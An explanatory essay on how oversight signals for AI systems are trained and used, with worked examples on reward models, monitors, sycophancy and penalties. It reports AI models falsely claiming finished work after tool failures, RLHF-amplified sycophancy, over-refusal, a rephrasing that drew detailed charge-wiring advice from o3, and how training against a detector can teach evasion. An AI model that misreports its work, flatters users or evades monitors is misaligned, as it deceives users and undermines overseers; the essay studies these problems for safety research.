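# Should oversight signals learn what is acceptable or what is unacceptable?

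## What an oversight signal is and the four ways to teach one

An oversight signal is a score or verdict on the behaviour of an AI system. Developers use them to train language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling other programs), and to monitor these systems in use. A signal can come from something as crude as a list of banned phrases, but more often it comes from another trained model that scores conversations.

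An oversight signal can learn what to look for from examples of good behaviour, examples of bad behaviour, records of normal behaviour alone, or examples of behaviour that follows a written rule and behaviour that breaks it. The choice matters most for unanticipated failures, which are kinds of bad behaviour that appear in none of the signal's rules or examples.

### Training and monitoring

In training, the signal scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In use, the signal works as a monitor. It scores each conversation, and when the score passes a set level, the surrounding software blocks the reply or sends it to a person. The same kind of model can often do either job. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector that marks the words where a language model has made something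 up, and notes that the detector is similar in form to a model built to give rewards and might supply them.

Yet the size of the gaps between scores matters for training and hardly matters for a monitor, which needs only to score bad cases above a threshold and harmless ones below it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the standard method in which a language model learns from a reward model, a model that gives higher scores to better responses. The paper separates the reward model's accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the spread of its scores over the outputs that the language model is likely to produce. It proves a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the reward by a given amount. This limit is proportional to the variance to the power of minus one third, so a variance a thousand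 times smaller makes the limit ten times longer. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach very slowly. For example, a filter that gives a recipe for nerve gas a score of one and everything else a score of zero could be an excellent monitor, but a model that hardly ever writes such recipes would learn next to nothing from it.

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so the difference between two scores is meaningful but a single score is not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore calls for a separate calibration step before anyone uses a single score as a safety gate.

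Using one signal for both training and monitoring creates another problem, because training changes what the monitor watches. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example. Suppose that 10% of the training methods on a developer's list produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who runs the test only at the end and discards every model that fails therefore finishes with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead penalises models for failing the test during training, and a tiny change would let a misaligned model pass, training will probably find that change, and the chance of an aligned model stays near 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10%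 chance after training against the test is a judgement about how training behaves, as the post acknowledges, and assumes that the test is easy to get round.

That assumption can fail. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to correct false claims, using scores from probes as the reward. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and they are usually used for monitoring. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the model. After 360 steps, they selected good corrections equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, so the training had taught the behaviour without spoiling the measure. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that heavier optimisation might change this. They also used separate probes to detect the false claims, and never trained the model directly against those.

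### What each approach learns from

A reward model learns from judgements by people or another AI about which responses are better. A rejection-only signal learns from bad outputs and penalises whatever resembles them, but never rewards anything. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal or safe behaviour and measures how far a new case is from it. A constraint classifier starts from a written rule and learns from examples that follow it and examples that break it. Many guard models, which are language models that label conversations safe or unsafe, are constraint classifiers.

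| Approach | What it learns from | What it does with a case unlike any example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Better and worse responses | Extrapolates a score, which may be high or low |
| Rejection-only signal | Bad outputs | Lets the case pass |
| Anomaly detector | Normal or safe behaviour | Flags the case |
| Constraint classifier | Both sides of a written rule | Guesses from the nearest side of its boundary |

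Computer security has an older version of the same choice. An allowlist permits only what is on it, and a blocklist permits everything except what is on it. Both lists will have gaps, but gaps in an allowlist are easier to notice. A legitimate user left off an allowlist will quickly complain, whereas an intruder left off a blocklist has no reason to report it, so nobody may notice for years. Security engineers have therefore long preferred to deny access by default and grant exceptions.

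A rejection-only signal is in effect a learned blocklist, which accepts unfamiliar cases by default, and an anomaly detector is in effect a learned allowlist, which rejects them. Reward models and constraint classifiers have no fixed default. Their output on an unfamiliar case depends on which training examples the case resembles, and that may be hard for a developer to predict. Even the two fixed defaults are less firm than in a real list, because a learned signal relies on resemblance and can fail to distinguish situations that a person would easily tell apart.

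### The failed booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a dentist's appointment. The assistant calls a calendar program and gets an error, but tells the user that it has booked Tuesday at three. In the data used to teach the oversight signal, every such call had worked. This example is adapted from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which studies how safety monitors handle situations unlike their training data.

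Real agents do this often enough that researchers have named it and built tests for it. *HINTBench* (2026) lists it as a "state false report" and gives the example of an agent that reports an email as sent after sending failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses 100 synthetic tasks to test what agents report after something goes wrong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded customer-service runs by eight families of models. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent ended by claiming it had done the job.

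A reward model's training data probably includes many bookings, and its raters probably preferred clear confirmations to vague ones. The false reply is a clear confirmation, so it may well score high, while an honest report of the error resembles the unhelpful answers that raters marked down. If the raters had also compared honest and dishonest replies on other subjects, the honest report could score higher. Advani found a similar bias in general-purpose language models judging whether an agent had finished its task. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs containing words that suggest completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, regardless of what had happened. Those judges were not reward models, so the evidence is only suggestive here.

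The rejection-only signal has examples of, say, insults, leaked passwords and dangerous recipes. A polite message about a dentist resembles none of them, so it gets no penalty and training doesn't change the assistant's habit.

An anomaly detector is designed to flag anything unusual, so it flags a conversation when an error message appears where there has always been a confirmation. It would also flag an honest reply to that error, because it reacts to the error and not to the lie, which reads like any other confirmation. In practice, the monitors that Feng and colleagues tested, including those with an anomaly detector added, missed nearly all conversations of this kind. Failures without an error message are probably even harder to catch. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that returned unusable data.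 Under a typical deployment prompt, the model never gave a dishonest report when the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool returned the status "ok" with the requested value blacked out, 45.3% of the model's reports were dishonest, either presenting a value it did not have or giving a false reason for withholding one. The dishonest reports were thus concentrated where the tool's output looked most like success, which leaves an anomaly detector little that is unusual to flag.

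The constraint classifier may use a rule against deceiving users. Its examples of deception might be invented medical facts or denials of being an AI, while its examples of honest conduct include every successful booking. The new conversation most resembles those bookings, so the classifier passes it. The guard model in the illustration by Feng and colleagues makes a similar error. Its training data included function calls only in conversations labelled safe, so it classifies the failed call as safe too. Adding false claims of finished work to the constraint classifier's examples of deception might have led it to flag the new conversation.

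### Counting the errors

A monitor can miss a bad conversation or flag a harmless one. A developer can make one error less common, but the other more common, by moving the threshold, which is the score above which the monitor flags a conversation. For example, a hypothetical monitor might score 100 bad conversations and 1,000 harmless ones from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious conversations.

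| Threshold | Bad conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 75 of 100 | 80 of 1,000 | 75% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 95 of 100 | 300 of 1,000 | 95% | 30% |

Recall is the share of bad cases the monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. When the threshold is lowered from 0.9 to 0.3, the monitor catches 55 more bad conversations but also raises 290 more false alarms. Where bad conversations are rare, even the 1% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

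Researchers often want a single number for the whole trade-off. One is FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of bad cases, which is 30% here. Another is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one bad and one harmless conversation in which the bad one has the higher score. There are 100,000 such pairs here, so if the bad conversation scores higher in 91,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.91. A monitor that scored at random would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. In the customer-service runs, none of the AI judges that Advani tried got above 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones, while simple classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.83 on tasks they had not seen.

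A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. The invented monitor has an AUROC of 0.91 but misses 60 of the 100 bad conversations at the 1% setting, which may be the only setting its operators can use. Feng and colleagues report recall at this setting. They choose the threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations score above it, then count how many bad conversations do. Those harmless conversations resemble the training data, so the 1% rate may not hold for harmless conversations of an unfamiliar kind.

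### Better and acceptable

A threshold makes sense only if a given score means the same thing from one conversation to the next. The usual reward model offers no such assurance. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and the standard formula for learning from them is the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have scores a and b, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers the response with score a at

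P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% probability that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of −7 and −9, because only the difference between the scores matters. Adding the same constant to both therefore has no effect on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that the training objective determines which of two responses should score higher, but not whether either is good. If a rater compares two replies that both falsely confirm the dentist's appointment and prefers the courteous one to the curt one, the courteous reply is recorded as the chosen response even though it is false.

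*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) measures how this affects best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one to send. On hard prompts, the chosen response may only be the least bad of the N. The number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

Their remedy is to let raters reject every response. The score is then the natural logarithm of the probability that a rater picks the response divided by the probability that the rater rejects them all. If raters pick a response 60% of the time and reject everything 20% of the time, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score above zero means raters are more likely to pick the response than to reject them all. Using this score as a guardrail, Rho and Lee cut the number of unacceptable responses that got through by 70% compared with ordinary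 best-of-N. (They count an acceptable response as the positive case, so their "false positive rate" is the share of bad responses that the model approves, the reverse of the usage above.) The zero point still depends on the raters' tolerance, which Rho and Lee expect to be stricter for a factual question than for a creative one. It also depends on what the raters could see, so a rater who never saw the calendar's error message would accept the false booking.

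## The case for scoring what is good

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, but they do have a direction, because training can always push a system towards a higher score. Supporters of scoring what is good argue that prohibitions cannot supply this direction, since an assistant could avoid ever writing malware or leaking a password by refusing every request. As OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* puts it, "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". Anthropic gives its Claude models seven absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Claude's Constitution* that refusal is always compatible with all seven, but that refusing too much has serious downsides, so they never count unhelpfulness as trivially safe.

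*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest version of the argument. It argues that a system that has only learned to avoid known failures can end up anywhere in a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". Developers add prohibitions one at a time, sometimes after the harm has happened, and the list becomes harder to complete as systems act with more freedom. A positive target could guide a system where nobody has written a prohibition. The paper is a position paper without experiments and presents this benefit as a possibility. It also concedes that people can agree more easily on what counts as preventing harm than on what counts as flourishing.

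Even some opponents accept part of the case. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, wants developers to teach models mainly what people reject, but concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to describe in negative terms.

A graded score can also rank responses that no rule covers. Suppose a user sends an assistant the first chapter of her novel and asks whether she should leave her job to finish it. The assistant could tell her to resign tomorrow, decline to comment, or give an honest opinion of the chapter and ask how long her savings would last. A typical list of prohibitions would allow all three responses. A reward model trained on comparisons of advice about other subjects can rank them, but the ranking will be right only if the qualities that raters rewarded in those comparisons are the ones that matter here.

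Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules for a related reason. A model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this is not in the person's interest, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. They accept that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate.

### From comparisons to a trained model

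Reward learning starts with raters choosing between pairs of responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that developers ask for choices instead of scores because a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but may be quite sure which of two responses is more accurate or safer.

In another version of the failed dentist's booking example, the raters can see the calendar's error message. Response A reports the error and response B falsely confirms the appointment. Of 100 raters, 80 prefer A.

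The next step is to fit a reward model, r, to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response. Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. The formula then gives a 43% chance that a rater prefers A, far below the 80% of raters who chose it. For each rater, the training algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that rater's choice. The loss is 0.85 for a rater who chose A and 0.55 for one who chose B, or 0.79 on average. The algorithm reduces this average by raising A's score relative to B's until the formula gives 80%, which happens when A's score is ln 4, or about 1.39, above B's. The average loss is then 0.50 and cannot fall further because the raters disagree with one another.

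Scores of 1.39 for A and 0 for B therefore fit the raters' choices perfectly. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters to score many thousands of responses. Learning from this comparison also changes the scores of other honest reports and false confirmations, which is how the model can rank cases that no rater has seen.

The last step uses r to train the language model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards the model for responses with high r and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the ideal solution, in which the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(βr). The parameter β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

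If the original model reports the error 20% of the time and falsely confirms 80% of the time, then with β at 1 the honest report has a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the false confirmation has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The weights are equal, so the trained model is honest half the time. With β at 2, the honest report's weight rises to 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 while the false confirmation's stays at 0.8, so the model is honest 80% of the time. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing here, just as it changed nothing in the fitting. Adding 100, for example, would multiply both weights by the same number, which cancels when the weights are turned into probabilities. This last step therefore doesn't set a line between acceptable and unacceptable responses either.

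The formula also assumes that one number per response can represent what raters prefer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a case where it cannot. Suppose raters prefer X to each of Y and Z 52.5% of the time, and Y to Z 62% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for X, 0.33 for Y and 0 for Z. Y's wide margin over Z lifts its score above X's, even though raters prefer X to Y in direct comparisons. Training a model on these scores would push it towards Y.

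### Safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI put much of this argument into practice when it changed its safety training. Its earlier models, including the reasoning model o3, had learned to judge a request and then either answer it in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this approach went wrong. They asked o3 for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in detail when they phrased the question as an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

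The new method, which OpenAI first used in GPT-5, scores the response instead of the request. The model first studies examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

reward = h × s.

Here s measures safety, from 0 for a severe or definite breach of OpenAI's written policy to 1 for full compliance. Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn it by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's goals in some other way, for example with a well-explained refusal. Some invented scores for the pyrotechnics question show the effect:

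| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and the relevant safety standards | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the two scores were added, the full instructions would score 0.9, and a very helpful answer could partly make up for a serious breach. Multiplying the scores prevents this and gives the reward a meaningful zero, which a Bradley-Terry score lacks, but that zero comes from the written policy. Safe completion therefore uses a positive score constrained by a rule, and its results support that combination more than they support positive scoring alone.

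To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and had a reasoning model grade their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and rewards the safety advice and alternatives that safe-completion training encourages.

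The human ratings are harder to dismiss. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly judging by their own sense of what was dangerous. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%.

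The gap between OpenAI's released models was wider. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But these two models differ in much more than their safety training. In the matched pair, safe-completion training left safety on the biological prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

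OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends the approach by using the rate of safe completions as its main measure on difficult prompts and applying it to agents' actions as well as their words. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones.

Refusal remains important, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also still counts refusals as successes for cyberattacks. In a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but tries to make the replies to those requests more constructive.

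### When agreement earns the reward

Critics of positive scores object that training increases whatever tends to accompany a high score, and that people approve of things besides quality. Laukkonen and colleagues want a positive target, but they make the same criticism of preference data, saying that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false.

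Shapira and colleagues derive exactly when RLHF makes it worse. Let g be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Under ideal training, the rate of agreement changes by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the original model's responses and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the same responses. Agreement rises if agreeing responses tend to carry larger weights, and falls if corrections do.

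Suppose a model originally agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.69 higher than every correction. With β at 1, this doubles the weight of agreement from 0.3 to 0.6, while the weight of correction stays at 0.7, so the trained model agrees 46% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 63% of the time, which means a modest bias in the score has more than doubled the rate of a fault that nobody meant to reward.

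Real scores vary among both agreeing responses and corrections, and which scores matter depends on how strongly training optimizes for them. Under weak optimization, agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can dominate, so sycophancy may grow even if corrections score higher on average. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief before training is largely protected, because it produces few agreeing responses for training to reinforce.

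The bias comes from the raters. If the formula can represent their preferences exactly, agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections when the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average, because a few overwhelming wins for correction can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, best-of-N sampling chose agreement more often on those prompts as N grew,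 and correction more often on the others. The model was told whether to agree or correct, so the percentage may differ for responses written without that instruction.

These results count against the strongest form of the objection. Cheng argues that sycophancy is built into preference learning. On this account, a comparison reduces many considerations to one choice, that choice still reflects agreement, and more data will not remove it. Yet the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and in the theory agreement rises only where the scores favour it. Better raters should therefore help. Shapira and colleagues suspect, for instance, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. But they also see their findings as a reason to rely less on human preferences and more on explicit rules or AI feedback.

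They also propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty from any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.69 would cancel the advantage and hold agreement at 30%. They prove that the right penalty stops the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they have not tested this minimal version in training. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it can exploit errors in the reward (reward over-optimisation). Someone also has to know about sycophancy before adding a penalty for it, so the correction does not protect against other faults that please raters but have not yet been identified.

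### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with memory changes and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the button data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

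The tests before release also missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were hardly an independent check, since they measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

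OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI has since added such tests, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised training that would explicitly steer models away from sycophancy. The episode is still limited evidence against positive scoring. By OpenAI's account, one reward signal had been limiting sycophancy before another helped increase it, so the choice and weighting of the rewards mattered. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the individual changes.

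### Reading a reward as evidence

A reward can also go wrong in situations its designer never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants, but only in the kinds of situation the designer wrote it for.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward has no penalty for lava. If the robot later meets lava on the shortest route and takes the reward literally, it will drive into the lava.

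The proposed method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good results in the settings they have in mind. Formally, the probability that a designer writes down a particular reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is how much the designer would truly value what the robot does with that reward in the training environment, and β is the designer's skill. Given the reward that Alice wrote, Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each thing she might really want. The robot can learn a good deal from her choice about how she values grass but nothing about how she values lava, because it would have behaved the same on maps without lava whether her reward punished lava, ignored it or favoured it.

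The robot must then decide how to act given its uncertainty. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or +5 points a square. A direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour takes ten steps and crosses none.

| Route | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −16 | −6 | +4 | −6 | −16 |
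| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward still drives through the lava if it maximises the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

The arbitrary constant causes trouble here too. If we subtract 30 from both routes' totals in the column where lava is worth +5, the direct route still scores higher in that column. But the worst cases become −26 for the direct route and −40 for the detour, so the cautious robot now chooses the lava. Caution across several possible rewards requires a common reference point, which ordinary reward learning does not provide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the best one set typical behaviour in the training environment to zero.

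In their simulated grid worlds, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers and nobody had defined lava as a category. The task became much harder when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. An oversight signal that labels a failed booking as successful creates the same difficulty, because the method can be cautious only about differences that remain in its input.

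The method requires the robot to know which environments the designer considered and roughly how competent the designer was. It also needs a range of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written down, but the robot must start with a probability for each possible reward. The calculations also require solving planning problems, which is slow in complicated environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by asking for a separate reward for each environment and combining these rewards as separate pieces of evidence.

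Caution can also make a robot miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. They expect the robot to make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer about such cases than by always staying away.

Inverse reward design also doesn't deal with sycophancy, which arises in familiar situations. The thumbs-up ratings came from ordinary ChatGPT users having ordinary conversations, the setting for which OpenAI had designed the reward. The method would have treated the reward as reliable there, because it assumes that a designer's reward works reasonably well in the intended setting and that any mistakes are unsystematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors by the designer to later work.

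## The case for learning only what is rejected

If raters favour flattery, flattering responses will get higher scores from a system built on their preferences. Cheng proposes that raters say what is wrong with one response instead of choosing the better of two. In a position paper with no experiments of its own, Cheng makes a general argument for building oversight mainly from rejections.

Cheng thinks nobody can fully write down what makes one response better than another, because each quality depends on the others. For example, what the reader already knows affects both the right amount of detail and what counts as concise. Mistakes are supposed to be simpler, because each prohibition either applies or doesn't, regardless of the others. A person can check one without knowing everything else that people value, and the answer doesn't change with context. Nobody needs a theory of good writing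 to see that a response is wrong to call Paris the capital of Germany.

Prohibitions also accumulate. Suppose an assistant could give 1,000 replies to a question, and a ban on invented citations rules out 200 of them. A ban on revealing private data might rule out 50 more, or none, but it can't allow any of the 200 again. Comparisons don't accumulate this way, because raters may prefer a detailed reply in one context and a brief one in another. Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions almost every remaining reply is acceptable, and that a model's original training gives it enough language skill to find one.

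But a shrinking set of replies can still contain the same failures. If 300 of the 1,000 replies are bad in a way that nobody has listed, and the prohibitions remove 400 others, the unlisted failures make up 50% of the remaining replies, up from 30%. Cheng's conclusion therefore depends on the list of errors being finite and nearly complete.

Cheng also appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirming cases can prove. Likewise, a thousand harmless replies don't show that an assistant is safe, since a single leaked password would show that it isn't. This supports taking rejections seriously, but it also means that a response can pass every known test and still be unacceptable.

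### Rights as limits

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) draws a similar idea from law, proposing that advanced AI systems should respect a list of negative rights. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference, whereas positive rights entitle people to something, such as education. An AI system would still need a goal. A cleaning robot, for example, would try to keep the house clean, but it could not injure visitors or damage their belongings to do so.

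Bajgar and Horenovsky choose negative rights partly because countries already agree on many of them, and partly because it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide health care or a pension. They also expect broad rights to cover new situations better than narrow rules written in response to past problems. They mention a right not to be lied to by AI systems as a possible addition. An assistant that falsely confirmed a dentist's appointment would violate that right even if nobody had anticipated calendar errors.

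A phrase such as "the right to life" is too vague for a program to apply. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define acceptable behaviour as whatever a particular court or similar body would judge to respect human rights. The AI system would learn to predict these judgments from past cases, statutes and direct feedback, and would use its predictions to check its plans before acting. It would reject plans with a high risk of a violation. When choosing among the remaining plans, it would count smaller risks against them.

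They also suggest setting the penalty for a violation at R/p, where R is the most reward the system can earn from its task and p is best read as the risk of a violation at which the expected penalty should cancel that whole reward. If R is 100 and p is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 1,000,000. A plan with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation then has an expected penalty of 100, which equals R.

Human rights are harder to separate from one another than Cheng's prohibitions, though. When free speech conflicts with privacy, a court has to weigh them against each other case by case. Most human rights require this weighing, with rare exceptions such as the right not to be tortured, so whether one prohibition applies can depend on another.

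The proposed predictor would learn from judgments that allowed behaviour as well as judgments that condemned it. When unsure, the system would prefer plans that people had approved before, or ask for help. The proposal therefore supports writing rules in negative terms much more than it supports learning from bad examples alone.

### Where the probability goes

A penalty doesn't specify what a model should do instead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) explains what happens to the probability taken away from a penalised response.

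A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose the model picks token y, which had probability p(y). If the response turns out to be right and earns a reward of +1, training changes the logits in proportion to

chosen token y: +p(y) × (1 − p(y))

any other token v: −p(v) × p(y).

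If the response is wrong and earns −1, the signs reverse:

chosen token y: −p(y) × (1 − p(y))

any other token v: +p(v) × p(y).

Suppose the dentist's calendar fails again and the assistant's next token commits it to one of four replies. The oversight signal has learned from examples of rudeness but not from false confirmations. The assistant picks the rude reply and gets a penalty. The last column shows the result if the logits change by exactly the amounts in the formula.

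| Reply | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudely blames the user (picked) | 50% | −0.25 | 41.0% |
| Falsely confirms the booking | 30% | +0.15 | 36.7% |
| Reports the error | 15% | +0.075 | 17.0% |
| Gives up without explanation | 5% | +0.025 | 5.4% |

The false confirmation gains almost three-quarters of the probability that the rude reply loses, but only because it was already the most likely alternative. If the honest report had started at 30%, it would have gained the most instead. Penalties therefore work well when the model's next most likely response is good, but they can make an unanticipated failure more likely when that response is bad.

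Rewarding an honest report would lower the logits of the other three replies, including the false confirmation, even if nobody had recognised false confirmations as a problem. But a reward also lowers the logits of good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues argue that repeated rewards make a model too confident in the few responses that happened to succeed, while penalties end once the model stops making the mistake.

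They see another advantage in the factor 1 − p(y), which makes the change small when the model is nearly certain of a token. Penalising a wrong answer to a maths problem therefore does little damage to the model's grammar. However, the same factor makes confident bad habits hard to correct. If the assistant picked the rude reply 99% of the time, the formula would lower its logit by only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 in the example.

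### Training on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested penalties on mathematics, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The models wrote eight solutions to each problem. One version of each model learned only from its correct solutions, another only from its wrong ones, and others from both.

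The researchers measured Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| Both, using the standard algorithm PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
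| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Training with penalties alone produced nearly all of the improvement on a single attempt. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, so the model solved as many problems in 256 attempts as it had before training. With rewards alone, it solved fewer than before training.

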